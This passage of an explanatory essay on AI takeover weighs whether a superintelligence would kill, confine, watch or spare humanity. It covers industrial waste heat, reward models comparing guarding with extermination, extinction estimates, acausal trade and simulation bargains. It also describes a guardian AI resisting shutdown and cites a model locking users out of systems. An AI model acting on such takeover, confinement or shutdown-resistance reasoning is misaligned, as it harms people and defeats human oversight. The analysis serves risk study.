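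MacAskill compares the last step to the US Supreme Court summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to ask what they meant. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) also suggest that a regime could deal with disloyal staff by saving a copy of a perfectly loyal AI and continually replacing its workforce with fresh copies.

The rulers in this example are human, but a superintelligence could use the same methods to keep people confined. It wouldn't die of old age, and it could use copies of itself as guards. If a copy began to sympathise with families it had guarded for ten years, the superintelligence could reset it to its original state overnight.

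Control also wouldn't have to be permanent from the start. MacAskill describes a "lock-in escape velocity", at which a ruler uses each period in power to make the next, longer period more secure. If the chance of losing power is 5% in the first period and halves in each later one, the ruler has about a 90% chance of never losing it. If the chance instead stays at 5%, the ruler will more likely than not have lost power by the end of the fourteenth period.

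A superintelligence might eventually not need to guard people. MacAskill points out that a dictator who could design the next generation could make citizens who were certain never to rebel, and so wouldn't have to watch them. The office creatures in *AI 2027* fit this description, since the AI made them to approve of everything it does.

### Software rots too

The economist Robin Hanson isn't convinced that AI would make rulers or their values so stable. In Overcoming Bias' *MacAskill on Value Lock-In*, he argues that immortality isn't enough, because companies, cities and nations have no natural lifespan either, yet their values often change a great deal. Software can last forever in principle, but it "consistently rots". Hanson also doubts that a single AI would suddenly take over the world, which is the only scenario offered that he thinks might lead to such lasting control.

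The comparison with companies is weaker than the one with software, because a company can't restore its founders from a backup. An old program stops working, even though its instructions are exactly the same, because everything around it has changed. A reloaded guard could have a similar problem. It would have its original goal, but it might not understand the latest technology or recognise a new kind of rival. The AI would have to let its guards learn, then check that they hadn't learned to want something else. The original copy might be a poor judge of this, just as Madison might struggle with a case about encryption.

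*Algorithmic A-Legality* (2025) argues that autonomous AI will make authoritarian states less secure in the long term. AI agents can break the law and undermine a regime, but they feel no loyalty to it, and it can't deter them with punishment as it deters people. This is mainly a problem for human rulers. A superintelligence could avoid it by giving its AI guards the same goals it has, but it would first have to solve its own version of the alignment problem.

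Exact copies of the AI would make that problem easier. But the AI would also want better guards as technology improved, and a more capable successor might not share its goals. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* suggests that the first AIs to match people might take this danger seriously enough to stop anyone from building more capable ones, possibly for decades. One reader thought this unlikely, because an AI might be less attached to its present values than many people are to theirs.

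There is also little evidence about any of this. Holden Karnofsky listed lock-in among the weakest points of his case that this century could be the most important in history. In *Weak point in “most important century”*, on his blog Cold Takes, he called his treatment of it "pretty hand-wavy" and said that no in-depth technical report supported it. Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman later made a much more detailed argument, but only about what would be technically feasible. Nobody has observed an institution run by AI for even a few decades.

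Hanson's objections matter most for the claim that a regime could last for millions or billions of years. An AI that confined people only for its own safety might not need to do so for nearly that long. It would need to stop people from building a rival only until its lead and defences were so great that nothing they built could threaten it. If it kept improving, this might take years or decades.

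## Would an indifferent superintelligence kill people, confine them, watch them or leave them alone?

A superintelligence that could keep people under guard using few resources wouldn't need to kill them to be safe from them. But it might still kill them by taking the land they live on, or by ruining that land while doing something else.

An indifferent superintelligence might kill people deliberately because they are a threat. In that case, they could in principle save themselves by giving up their weapons and chip factories. Or it might kill them as a by-product of using the Earth's energy and matter, like the dam builder in Stephen Hawking's analogy who floods an anthill. Surrender wouldn't help then, because the AI would have to build less or build differently to spare them.

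### How industrial growth could kill everyone

In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares describes how an AI could kill everyone as a by-product of collecting as much energy as possible. It might surround the Sun with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere), and the Earth would freeze. It might also burn the Earth's plants and animals as fuel. The Sun holds far more energy than they do, but Soares points out that the AI could use both. It would gain by burning plants and animals as long as they contained more energy than it took to collect them.

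Paul Christiano replied that ordinary industry was a more likely danger than a Dyson sphere, because rapid growth could wreck the Earth's climate. Factories that build more factories would be enough to do this, without exotic technology.

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates how fast such growth could be. Today there is little point in building many more factories, because nobody would be free to work in them. People therefore consume about four fifths of what they produce, and most of the rest replaces worn-out equipment. If AI and robots did all the work, they could put most of their output into building more robots and factories.

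Binder calculated the maximum growth rate of a fully automated economy from US government tables of what each of 402 industries bought from the others in 2017. With that year's production methods, the economy could double its physical output about once a year, or in well under two years allowing for construction time. Growth would start more slowly because few robots exist yet. Electricity generation would take about four years to double and another two to double again. Binder assumes no new technology and no superintelligence, so a superintelligence could probably grow its industry faster.

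Nearly all the energy that machines use ends up as heat. People now use about 18 terawatts, while the Earth absorbs about 121,500 terawatts of sunlight, so this waste heat hardly matters. Naudé (2026), in *The Industrial Revolution Reconsidered*, calculates that if a superintelligence raised energy use by 35% a year, the oceans would boil in about 26 years. Naudé also assumes that energy use would grow a tenth more slowly than the economy, which would extend this to about 30 years.

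The calculation uses a law of physics under which the heat a body radiates rises with the fourth power of its absolute temperature. The Earth's average temperature is about 288 kelvin, or 15 °C, and with waste heat *W* in terawatts it would settle at

288 × ((121,500 + *W*) / 121,500)^(1/4).

The same formula shows what would happen on the way to boiling.

| Warming from waste heat alone | Energy use compared with today | Doublings needed |
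|---|---|---|
| 1 °C | 94 times | 6.6 |
| 5 °C | 480 times | 8.9 |
| 10 °C | 990 times | 9.9 |
| 85 °C (the oceans boil) | 12,200 times | 13.6 |

If the first two doublings took six years, as in Binder's estimate for electricity, and each later one took a year, waste heat would warm the Earth by 10 °C after about 14 years. The first degree of warming would take nearly seven doublings, or almost 11 years, and the other nine degrees would take only about three more years. Many places would become deadly before the warming reached 10 °C, because people die after about six hours in air so hot and humid that sweating no longer cools them.

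This formula leaves out the climate's response. For example, warmer air would hold more water vapour, which would trap more heat. The formula also applies only to energy that wouldn't otherwise have warmed the planet, such as energy from fusion reactors or solar power beamed down from space. Solar panels on the ground mostly use sunlight that would have warmed the Earth anyway, but covering all the world's land with them would supply only about 300 times today's energy use, or about eight doublings, and leave no room for farms. *Waste Heat and Habitability* (2024) applies similar reasoning to Earth-like planets in general, and calculates how continued growth in energy use would harm living things and eventually remove all liquid water.

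An AI would have its own reason to stop before the oceans boiled, because its machines would need cooling. But machines can work at temperatures that would kill people, and an indifferent AI would set the limit to suit the machines.

### What it would cost to spare them

Christiano guessed that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing people than by sparing them. He thought sparing them would set the AI back mainly through delay. Keeping the Earth habitable would slow its growth by closer to a month than a year, or perhaps by only hours or days if AI advanced as fast as MIRI expects. In Redwood Research's notes on deaths from a takeover, Greenblatt (2025) similarly estimates a delay of probably under a month and very likely under a year, which would lose the AI less than a billionth of the resources it could eventually reach.

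A month's delay would matter little in the long run, even to an industry that doubles every year. Because the universe is expanding, distant galaxies keep passing out of reach, and an AI that set off later would reach fewer of them. If they pass out of reach over roughly ten billion years, a month's delay would lose the AI about one part in 120 billion of what it could have reached.

The Earth intercepts about one part in 2.2 billion of the Sun's light, so an AI that built collectors all around the Sun would lose about that fraction of its energy by leaving a gap for the Earth. This is close to the upper end of Christiano's range.

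People could survive on much less than a whole planet. Greenblatt expects that preserving the Earth would take the most resources, keeping people in a shelter would take fewer, and running scans of their brains on computers would take fewer still, perhaps a trillionth of what the AI has. Growing food for everyone would take only about a fifth of a trillionth of the Sun's output. An AI with a small use for people would have little reason to keep the oceans and forests for them. It might put them in a sealed habitat and use the rest of the planet, so people could be confined even if the AI had nothing to fear from them.

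These estimates are informal, and they assume that the AI's ambitions extend across galaxies and billions of years. Christiano notes that an AI might instead want to turn the Earth itself into a giant data centre, in which case sparing people would mean giving up a significant part of what it wanted. It might also care much more about the near future. If it valued rewards 1% less for each month it had to wait, it would lose 1% of everything it hoped to gain from a month's delay, which is ten million times as much as a billionth. Greenblatt accepts that sparing people could be a large sacrifice for such an impatient AI, but thinks it would also be less likely to attempt a takeover and more willing to make a deal.

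### Why a billionth could be enough

A superintelligence that gave people's lives no weight would let them die, because sparing them would take a billionth of its resources and gain it nothing. Its choice would be like that of a company buying a million identical screws when one supplier charges a cent less for the whole order. If the company doesn't care which supplier it uses, it will choose the cheaper one, however rich it is.

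Greenblatt thinks extinction is less likely than not after an AI takeover, but agrees about an indifferent AI. If AIs held effectively all power and had no reason at all to keep people alive, Greenblatt expects that everyone would die, probably as a by-product of industrial expansion. Soares likewise said his argument was about an utterly indifferent AI. Christiano's main objection was that few AIs would be that indifferent, and that with so little at stake for the AI, even a slight preference for people's survival or death would decide the matter. The estimates of how few resources it would take to spare people therefore show how little concern would be enough to change an AI's decision, not that an indifferent AI would spare them.

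The reasoning in the screw example also favours people's survival, because killing them takes effort too. An AI with no use for a remote valley and nothing to fear from the people there would waste resources by hunting them down. It would kill people deliberately only if the benefit to it outweighed the effort and resources required.

Deaths from waste heat are different because the AI wouldn't have to plan them. To prevent them, it would have to deliberately keep the air, water and temperature within the narrow range that people can survive. If it paid no attention to people, those in places it didn't affect would be safe, but a large enough industry would affect the whole planet.

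### Watching people or getting rid of them

The earlier model of shutdown can also be used to compare ways to deal with people as a threat. Saklakov used it only to compare compliance with confrontation, so the figures for monitoring below are an extension of that work. With a discount factor of 0.99 and a 1% risk of shutdown at each step, the AI's future was worth 50.25 times its reward per step, *r*. Permanently removing people as a threat, by killing them or in some other way, would raise this to 99*r* if the removal was certain to work and used up only the first step.

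Now suppose that the AI watches people instead, which uses none of its resources but leaves some risk that they will stop it. The table gives the value of watching for two AIs, one much more patient than the other.

| Residual risk per step | Discount factor 0.99 | Discount factor 0.9999 |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 50.25r | 99r |
| 0.1% | 91r | 909r |
| 0.01% | 99r | 5,000r |
| 0.0001% | 100r | 9,901r |
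| None, after removing people | 99r | 9,999r |

For the less patient AI, guards that cut the risk to 0.01% are as good as removing people, if removal has no penalty beyond the step it takes. With even better guards, watching people would be slightly better than removing them, because the AI wouldn't lose that step. The 0.01% guards would leave the patient AI with only half of what it could gain from removal, because it cares about such a long future that even a very small repeated risk would probably harm it eventually.

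Watching people is at least as good for the AI as removing them when the residual risk per step is no more than ((1 − γ) / γ)², where γ is the discount factor. That limit is about one in 10,000 for the less patient AI and one in 100 million for the patient one, so an AI that cares about rewards 100 times further into the future needs the residual risk to be 10,000 times lower.

Patience weakens the by-product argument. If sparing people delays everything by one step, the less patient AI loses 1% of its future value, while the patient one loses only 0.01%. The patient AI would therefore give up less to keep the Earth habitable, but it has more reason to kill people it can't fully control.

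A superintelligence might well be very patient, but the table probably overstates the danger this poses to people, because it assumes that the residual risk never falls. The risk would probably fall if the AI kept improving its defences. Suppose it starts at 0.01% and shrinks by 1% of its current value at each step. The chance that people ever succeed is then about 1%, and watching them is worth about 9,900r to the patient AI instead of 5,000r.

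The difference is large if an attempt to kill everyone could fail. Suppose people would destroy the AI if it failed. If its guards never improved, the patient AI would do better by attacking if its chance of success was above 50%. If they improved as above, the chance would have to be above 99%, because the AI would gain at most about 1% from a perfect attack and could lose everything in a failed one. An attack might be much safer later, but the AI would also gain less from it, because people would hardly be a threat by then.

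The model treats confinement like monitoring. If taking away chip factories cut the residual risk more than monitoring their use, the AI would weigh the extra reduction against the effort of enforcing the ban. Killing could leave a residual risk too, because some people might survive in bunkers or submarines. An attack that killed 99.9% of people would leave eight million survivors with no reason to cooperate.

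### What would change the choice

Many of these considerations come down to whether people could still endanger the AI and whether its industry would take over or ruin the places where people live. The table shows what an indifferent AI would most likely do for each combination of these two factors.

| | People could still endanger the AI | People couldn't endanger the AI |
|---|---|---|
| Its industry needs or ruins the places where people live | It has two reasons to kill them, and would keep under guard only those it needed | They die as a by-product, unless they are useful enough to keep in a shelter |
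| Its industry leaves those places alone | It watches them or restricts their technology, or kills them if it can't do so reliably | It ignores them |

A weak AI is more likely to kill people because they threaten it, since it may have no reliable guards. Christiano suggests that it might also threaten mass killing to make people back down, and then have to carry out the threat. Setting aside cases in which industrial growth wipes everyone out, Greenblatt guesses that a takeover would itself kill about a quarter of people on average, with a range from almost nobody to the majority and a 5% chance of extinction. Failed takeover attempts could also kill many people, and if there were many rogue AIs, it would be more likely that one of them could benefit from something like a pandemic.

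An AI that could accept a short delay to protect people in peacetime might not survive one during a war with other AIs. Christiano considers such a war the most likely reason for humanity to die after a takeover. If one AI's industry gets a few days ahead, the AIs as a group gain almost nothing, but that AI may win a much larger share of the resources. If two AIs start with equal industries that double every year, and one stops growing for a month to protect people, its rival will end the month with about 6% more industry. If their industries doubled every month, the rival would have twice as much.

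Soares doesn't expect long wars over resources, because he thinks a single AI could gain a decisive advantage quickly. Peace between several AIs wouldn't necessarily protect people. One reader of his post pointed out that the AIs could agree to divide everything among themselves and leave people out of the negotiations.

An AI would lose more by killing people while they were useful to it. Suppose an AI with a discount factor of 0.99 still needs human workers, and killing everyone would halve its reward for 200 steps while it built robots to replace them. That would reduce the value of killing them from 99r to about 56r. Killing them would still be slightly better for the AI than living with a 1% risk of shutdown, which is worth 50r, but much worse than watching people closely enough to cut the risk to 0.1%, which is worth 91r. The AI would then have a reason to keep people alive under guard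 until the robots were ready. After that, it would have less reason to keep them alive unless its guarding had improved.

### Could it just go somewhere else?

The case for coexistence is that nearly everything a superintelligence could want lies beyond the Earth, and that the abilities that would let it kill people would also help it avoid them. A city with enough money to drain a marsh for a road may also have enough to build the road around it. Greater ability makes both killing people and avoiding them easier, so we can't tell from ability alone which the AI would choose.

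Leaving might not take much energy. Lifting 1,000 tonnes out of the Earth's gravity takes at least 17 gigawatt-hours, which a large power station produces in less than a day, although rockets waste most of their energy. If an AI could start a self-sustaining industry on the Moon or an asteroid with 1,000 tonnes of machines, it could leave before its factories on Earth did much damage. If it needed millions of tonnes of equipment, it would have to build a much larger industry on Earth first.

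An AI might also choose not to expand as far as it could. Thompson cites a 2018 argument by the economist Joshua Gans that an AI trying to make as many paperclips as possible might not seize every resource, because it would have to delegate that work to other AIs it might not be able to control. This would be a serious problem for an AI that spread across the solar system, but it might matter less if the AI could send out exact copies of itself. Thompson sets the argument aside by assuming an AI strong enough to control its subordinates.

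Yudkowsky and Soares answer the case for coexistence in *Can the AI be satisfied to the point where it just leaves us alone?*, from If Anyone Builds It. They argue that an AI doesn't have to choose between the Earth and the rest of space because it can take both, just as people with plenty of land of their own still clear the forests where chimpanzees live. Both species of chimpanzee are endangered, even though many people like them and work to protect them. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that an AI wouldn't give up very much by leaving people alone, but it would give up something, so it would need a reason to do it.

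They also doubt that an AI would ever have enough. A diver who runs out of air will fight to reach the surface but won't hoard oxygen for life afterward, yet the same person may always want to make the world a little better. An AI with many goals could likewise be satisfied on nearly all of them and still want more resources for the last one. They add, as Bostrom does with the 32 paperclips, that even an AI with one modest goal could keep using resources to check and defend what it had done.

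The strongest argument in *So there's at least a chance of AI keeping us alive?*, from If Anyone Builds It, applies even to an AI that would be satisfied with a few solar systems. Such an AI would still start on Earth, and the most direct way to reach other solar systems might be to use up the Earth's resources first. People would then die because they were "at ground zero". If they survived that stage, they could still build a rival superintelligence, so the AI would have a reason to deal with them before it left. The article concludes that by far the most likely outcome is that the AI consumes the Earth for some purpose of its own and wipes out humanity in the process.

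This is a good answer to anyone who thinks the size of space is enough to keep people safe. Even some writers who reject MIRI's picture of AI expect competition for resources. Van Belle (2026), in *Moral Attitudes of Sentient ASI towards Humanity and Implications for AGI Development*, calls the paperclip scenario unrealistic but is still confident that a sentient superintelligence would put its own needs before those of people.

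But MIRI's confidence in the conclusion depends on how the AI would expand, which nobody knows. If the fastest route into space requires boiling the oceans, an indifferent AI would boil them. If it requires only a few rockets, the AI might do most of its building elsewhere, and people would survive longer.

Even if a superintelligence left the Earth, people might not have the planet to themselves for good. The Earth contains about half the matter in the four rocky planets, so it would be the obvious next source of material for an AI that was using up Mercury, Venus and Mars. Until then, the AI would have a reason to leave guards behind, because people who still had chip factories could build a rival and send it after the first AI. It would therefore be more likely to keep watching people than to leave them alone.

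## Would a little concern for people, or the interest of others, keep them alive?

A superintelligence that hardly cared about people might still spare them if that took only about a billionth of its resources. It might also spare them for selfish reasons, if someone else wanted people alive and had something to offer in return.

In the discussion of *But why would the AI kill us?*, Paul Christiano argues that an AI might care slightly about people. A trillionth of what humanity produces in a year is worth about $100. Christiano points out that most societies would spend far more than that on things they hardly care about, such as treating fictional characters well or respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. He expects an AI's preferences to form in a similarly messy way. People would be a natural subject for those preferences, since they made the AI and it had dealt with them. He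 could see putting the chance that it would care a little as low as 50%, but not 10%. An AI might also slightly dislike people.

Wealth alone wouldn't make an AI generous. Yudkowsky (2024), in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth a little sunlight*, compares asking an AI to leave the Earth its sunlight to asking Bernard Arnault, a Frenchman with $170 billion, for $77. Even if Arnault spent his whole fortune on random things that cost $77, he could buy only about 2.2 billion of them, and there are many more possible things to buy. Christiano can accept all of this, because he doesn't think an AI's small concerns would be random, since most of what today's AI systems learn from is about people.

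### What would a weak preference preserve?

Soares thinks making a superintelligence care about people even a tiny bit would be almost as hard as aligning it completely, because the concern would have to survive as the AI grew more capable and reflected on its values. He considers it moderately likely that an AI would care slightly about something like people, but he expects such an AI to replace people with an improved imitation. Similarly, people who set out to protect nature might change it deeply, for example so that wild animals no longer suffered.

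In a later reply to Greenblatt, Soares (posting as So8res) added that something other than the people now alive would probably satisfy such a preference better. One reader of Redwood Research's notes on deaths from a takeover compared this to satisfying a wish for a pet with a plush toy. The approving office creatures in *AI 2027* are a similar substitute for people.

This objection is good if the AI simply likes having people around, but weaker if the AI respects what existing creatures want, because someone who doesn't want to die gains nothing from being replaced by a happier copy. An AI like this might never create people if there weren't any, but it would leave existing people alone. Greenblatt thinks AIs could plausibly have this kind of respect, and asks whether humans who met aliens would really do something as bad as killing them if the aliens wanted to keep their own planet.

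Critics in the same discussion doubted that people are so tolerant. One imagined a planet whose inhabitants sincerely believed that the best future was to build a paperclip-making superintelligence and die, along with their children. Many people would want to intervene by force. Another critic argued that respect for others' wishes is such a specific motive that developers who could count on an AI having it would have solved most of the alignment problem. Greenblatt replied that people have some of it even though nobody set out to give it to them. But humans are only one example, and they had to live with others of about the same strength.

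### Peaches, apples and galaxies

An AI might care about people and still not set aside even a tiny share of its resources for them. Someone who values a peach at $5 and an apple at 5 cents buys only peaches, rather than spending 1% of their fruit budget on apples. The reader who gave this example added that a billionth of everything an AI could reach might be a whole galaxy, whose hundred billion stars it could use for something it liked better.

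Another reader of Redwood Research's notes imagined an AI that counts each human death as a loss of 1 point and each star it gains as 1,000 points. Killing eight billion people would be as bad for this AI as losing eight million stars, so it would give up the Sun to spare them. But each year of delay puts about three galaxies out of reach, according to figures from the philosopher Toby Ord that Matolcsi (2024) cites in *You can, in fact, bamboozle an unaligned AI into sparing your life*. A month's delay would therefore lose it about 25 billion stars. It would wait at most about 14 minutes to save everyone on Earth.

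An AI willing to give up a billionth of whatever it had would wait about five years, because those three galaxies are only one part in five billion of the reachable universe. Greenblatt uses "slight concern" to mean this willingness to give up a tiny fraction, even after learning how much that fraction could achieve. He argues that people often care in this way, and that even those who try to do the most good overall probably wouldn't kill everyone on Earth to gain another galaxy. An AI that cared only about how matter ended up arranged would have no such reluctance to kill them.

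Critics replied that this describes people better than it describes a machine trained to get as much of something as possible. An AI might also have many other small concerns. If it gave a billionth of its resources to each of a hundred million causes, it would give away a tenth of what it had, and it might start to drop some of them. The two sides disagree about whether an AI's concern for people would grow with its wealth, and almost the only evidence either has is human behaviour.

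### Greenblatt's estimate, piece by piece

Greenblatt's notes give probabilities for these arguments, assuming that a takeover has happened. Greenblatt estimates about an 85% chance that the AIs have at least a small motive to keep people alive, counting both their own concern and any reward from others. If they have that motive, Greenblatt estimates about a 20% chance that it isn't enough, because the AIs are impatient, are racing each other, or never get around to it. People and organisations are bad at acting on very small priorities, and AIs might be too.

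Together, these figures imply a roughly 70% chance that a small motive exists and is enough. Greenblatt also sees perhaps a 30% chance that the AIs care much more, enough to spend over a thousandth of their resources on people, and some chance that they don't want to expand quickly. Both possibilities improve people's prospects a little, leaving about a 25% chance that industrial growth kills a large share of humanity. The other causes add to that risk.

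| Cause of death | Deaths | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Industrial growth | 25% chance that a large share of people die | 15% |
| The takeover itself | A quarter of people on average, if growth doesn't kill everyone | 5%, if growth doesn't kill everyone |
| Active hostility | 8% chance that many people die | 4% |
| All causes together | About half of all people on average | 25% |

Hostility here includes harm done without hatred. Training might give an AI strong preferences about what people should be like, and Greenblatt counts it as death if an AI changes someone into an extremely different person without their consent, for example by rewiring their brain to approve of it. An AI might also harm people to carry out a threat against someone who cares about them.

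If we treat the three causes as independent, the chance of extinction is about 22%, close to Greenblatt's 25%. In the other 75% of cases, Greenblatt expects about 35% of people to die. This adds roughly 25 percentage points to the expected share of people who die, for a total of about half.

All these probabilities are guesses, and Greenblatt calls the notes low-effort and the topic very speculative. Only the claim that sparing people would take few resources is based on anything like a calculation. The most important estimate is the 85% chance that AIs would have at least slight concern for people or an outside reason to spare them. One reader who found the reasoning sensible still couldn't put that chance above 10% to 15%. Greenblatt agrees that AIs with no motive to spare people would let everyone die, so using that reader's figure would by itself raise the chance of extinction from 25%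 to at least 85%.

Greenblatt later became somewhat less optimistic. In the discussion of the notes, Greenblatt put the chance that AIs would care enough to keep people alive for the AIs' own reasons at about 35%, and the chance that trade would give them enough reason to do so at about 75%, provided that they cared about such trades and nobody offered more for something else. Greenblatt's estimate of the chance that industrial growth would kill more than half of humanity also rose to about 35%.

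### Why another reader expected 89%

Another reader of the notes expected about 89% of people to die in a takeover, mainly because intermediate death tolls seemed unlikely. The reader argued that people would fight back if they saw that the oceans were going to boil. Either they would defeat the AI early, or it would exterminate them to end the resistance. Hospitals, power grids and armies would limit deaths until they failed, and then deaths would rise steeply. The reader compared this to airliner accidents, most of which kill nobody, while about half of the fatal ones kill everyone on board.

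The reader gave a 29% chance that everyone would die or only a few would survive in something like a zoo, an 8% chance that between 1% and 99% of people would die, and a 63% chance that almost nobody would die. The 89% follows if the first two cases are the takeovers and the second kills half of humanity on average. These inputs are also guesses, and the figure counts a few people surviving in a zoo as nearly the same as extinction.

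The comparison with airliners is weak, because the physics of a crash has little to do with how an AI would treat people it had defeated. The point about resistance is stronger, but it depends on when the AI's industry becomes dangerous. Greenblatt assumes that the AIs already hold effectively all power by then, so people could no longer resist much. If the damage starts earlier, while people still have working armies, extermination becomes more likely.

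They also disagree about how violent the takeover itself would be. Greenblatt found it moderately persuasive that human coups usually kill only a small part of the population. Other readers objected that coup leaders need a population to rule and are afraid of sanctions from other countries, and that neither would restrain an AI. One suggested that an AI with enough working robots might start a nuclear war between human states as the quickest way to win. Greenblatt guessed that such a war would kill less than a quarter of humanity.

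### Would aliens pay for people?

Greenblatt bases about 60% of his optimism on outside reasons and 40% on the AI's own kindness. The simplest outside reason is trade with aliens. If an AI expected to meet other civilisations as it spread through space, it could keep people, or recordings of their brains, in case aliens wanted them. This could work even if most aliens didn't care about people, because the AI would need only one good trading partner.

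But that customer would have to want these particular people. Yudkowsky remarks that even if Arnault wanted a cookie enough to pay $77 for it, he wouldn't pay that much if he could buy one for less elsewhere. Similarly, kind aliens might be just as happy to create a trillion contented beings of their own. Other customers might prefer a frozen specimen of humanity to a living one, or want people altered to suit their tastes. Soares doesn't rule out a sale, but he thinks most versions would include a step that people would ordinarily call death.

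A superintelligence might also preserve its makers for the sake of its reputation. If it thought it might meet stronger civilisations, living and prosperous people would be evidence that it could be trusted with weaker parties. Killing people would be irreversible, and a civilisation it met later might object. Keeping them alive would use few of its resources and reduce that risk. This argument works even if no aliens exist, as long as the AI can't be sure of that.

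Sparing people would use so little of the AI's resources that it wouldn't prove much about the AI's character, just as giving away $77 doesn't prove much about a billionaire's. The AI could also forge the evidence or force people to smile for visitors. Other superintelligences might prefer to inspect its code. The AI would also have to weigh the uncertain benefit of sparing people against the more immediate danger that they would build a rival.

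### A test the AI can't rule out

Matolcsi proposes a way for people to give an AI an outside reason themselves. The idea goes back at least to a 2007 message by Rolf Nelson on an online forum, and Bostrom discusses a version of it in *Superintelligence*. Matolcsi's version works as follows:

1. Suppose that people, or a species like them, succeed in building an aligned superintelligence and spread through space.
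2. They run many simulations of societies that are about to build advanced AI. The simulations are good enough to fool an AI that has only just taken over.
3. If a simulated AI spares people, it gets 10 real planets to use as it likes. To qualify, it must permanently bind itself to let them live freely on Earth for at least a billion years, and it must do this before it tries to find out whether its world is real. An AI that fails gets at most a computer to run on.
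4. An AI that takes over the real Earth can't tell that it isn't in one of these simulations, so it has a reason to behave in the same way.

If an AI that wants as many paperclips as possible spares people, it gives up one planet if its world is real and gains 10 if it is in such a simulation. Sparing them is the better choice if it thinks the chance of being in one is above one in 11, or about 9%. If sparing people also meant a year's delay and the loss of three galaxies, 10 planets would be far too few. Matolcsi accepts this and would offer more planets, which he thinks would still be a tiny fraction of what a successful civilisation owned.

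He doesn't think the plan is a reliable defence. An AI might refuse to take unseen simulators seriously, or think of so many possible simulators that it couldn't guess what they wanted. It might also want something that no decent civilisation would let it do on 10 planets. During the takeover, improving its chance of winning the whole universe would be worth far more to it than the reward, so it might still use nuclear weapons if they helped.

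One reader pointed out that an AI could use the same trick after winning, by running its own simulations in which AIs that ignored people came to no harm, to reassure its younger self. Matolcsi replied that the simulations would take comparatively few resources, but that the AI would also have to offer its younger self more than people would for its cooperation. Many people would give up several planets to save the Earth, but an AI that wanted only paperclips would never trade several planets for one.

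### Bargains without contact

Soares's main objection is that the simulations don't add anything. An AI that cares about the whole universe, not just what it perceives, would ask only whether somebody somewhere would really reward it for sparing people. Matolcsi largely agrees about an ideally rational AI, but thinks the first AI to take over might not reason this way.

Without the simulations, the plan is a bargain between parties who can never communicate, which philosophers call acausal trade. Each side predicts what the other would do and acts on the prediction. Matolcsi compares it to insurance. Civilisations that don't yet know whether they will control their AI all adopt the same policy, and those that succeed later give up resources to help those that fail. Christiano finds the arguments for this kind of cooperation quite strong when the stakes for the AI are so small. Soares says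 that one version of these arguments has looked like "mumbojumbo" whenever he examined it closely.

The payers might live in other branches of the world. According to one interpretation of quantum mechanics, chance events split the world into branches, and people might align their AI in some of them. Soares doubts that these survivors could offer enough to save anyone. If success had required 75 fair coin flips to come out right, about one branch would survive for every 40 billion trillion lost. Even if the survivors gave up everything they owned, they would struggle to buy a single star for the people in the lost branches. They would also be competing with other bidders, including AIs with different goals.

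Matolcsi found odds like these hard to believe, because a few years of illnesses, scandals and wars could easily change the outcome. He also asked why Soares would work on AI safety if the outcome was nearly fixed. Soares answered that we can be unsure which way it is fixed. Soares agreed that the odds would be much better for branches that split off decades ago, since different people would have been born in them. But he said survivors in those branches would have many more lost worlds to choose from and less reason to pick this one.

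Soares had argued that the payers couldn't work out which doomed civilisations had really existed. After Matolcsi offered to settle the matter with a bet, Soares accepted that they could watch for real ones nearby that were about to lose control of an AI, and that some aliens might pay because they felt bound by such a bargain. He still thought the buyers' whims would matter a great deal, and expected people's future to be "weird rather than nice".

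The lucky civilisations also might not keep their side of the bargain, since they would already be safe. One critic compared Matolcsi's promise to a child's vow to spend all their money on comic books if they ever get rich. Matolcsi answered that a rich adult might well keep a solemn childhood promise to spend a hundred-millionth of their money on comic books.

### Alive, but where?

People who survive in these arguments aren't necessarily free. Greenblatt's figures all assume a takeover, so people are disempowered even if nobody dies. Greenblatt suggests an AI could expand at full speed until it was able to build shelters, pause while it moved everyone into them, and then finish ruining the planet.

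Scanning people's brains would delay the AI about as much as moving them into shelters. One reader thought an AI hoping for customers would prefer scanning, because it could sell a recording to almost anyone and rebuild the person later if a buyer wanted them alive. Greenblatt expected an AI that spared people for their own sake to respect the wishes of those who regard scanning as death, since keeping them physically alive wouldn't take much more. But Greenblatt doesn't count scanning as death if the person agrees to it or would accept it after reflection, so some survivors in the estimate may exist only as software. Another reader suspected that many religious people would rather die than have an AI copy them and trade them to an alien zoo.

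Buyers who cared about people might not care much about people's freedom either. The reader who expected the AI to prefer recordings suggested that advanced aliens might respect human choices about as much as people respect the choices of trees. Someone who is fond of a tree will water it and protect it from disease, but won't consider what the tree might prefer.

Matolcsi's plan is the most favourable to freedom because it specifies what the AI must do to earn its reward. An AI that left people free on Earth would get the full 10 planets, while one that killed everyone but ran copies of their minds would get two. But to earn the full reward, the AI must also prevent anyone from building another dangerous AI, so people would still live under some monitoring and confinement.

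## Would a superintelligence that meant well also confine or watch people?

An AI that cared a great deal about people could still have a reason to confine them, because people endanger themselves and each other. The American science fiction writer Jack Williamson imagined this in his 1947 story "With Folded Hands". An inventor who wants to end war builds robots and orders them "to serve and obey, and guard men from harm". The robots do every job better than people can, and they spread from planet to planet. They also forbid dangerous sports and scientific research, because somebody might get hurt. If people are unhappy under their care, the robots operate on their brains. The inventor tries to destroy the machine that controls the robots, but he fails because he designed it to resist human interference.

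The robots follow their order faithfully, but they give enormous weight to preventing harm and hardly any to liberty. Suppose a guardian counts a death as a loss of a million points, and a swim in the sea carries a one-in-a-million chance of drowning, so the expected loss from each swim is one point. The guardian allows the swim if it counts the swimmer's pleasure and freedom to choose as five points, but forbids it if it counts them as half a point, even though it has judged the risk correctly. A guardian that counted only deaths would forbid anything that carried a risk of death and didn't save lives.

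Such a guardian would also have to watch people, since many would swim anyway. It might also resist being switched off, for much the same reason that a self-driving car shouldn't let a toddler switch it off. But killing people would defeat its purpose, so it would rely mainly on confinement and monitoring. Existing models have occasionally done something similar. For example, Claude Opus 4 has locked users out of systems because they seemed to be doing something seriously wrong.

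The more serious argument for a superintelligent guardian is that it could protect people from each other. Many people would object if it stopped them from swimming, but far fewer would object if it stopped their neighbours from building a bomb.

### The urn of inventions

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. White balls are beneficial inventions, and grey ones are moderately harmful or mixed. A black ball is a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. People haven't drawn a black ball yet, which Bostrom puts down to luck, and they can't un-invent a technology once they have it.

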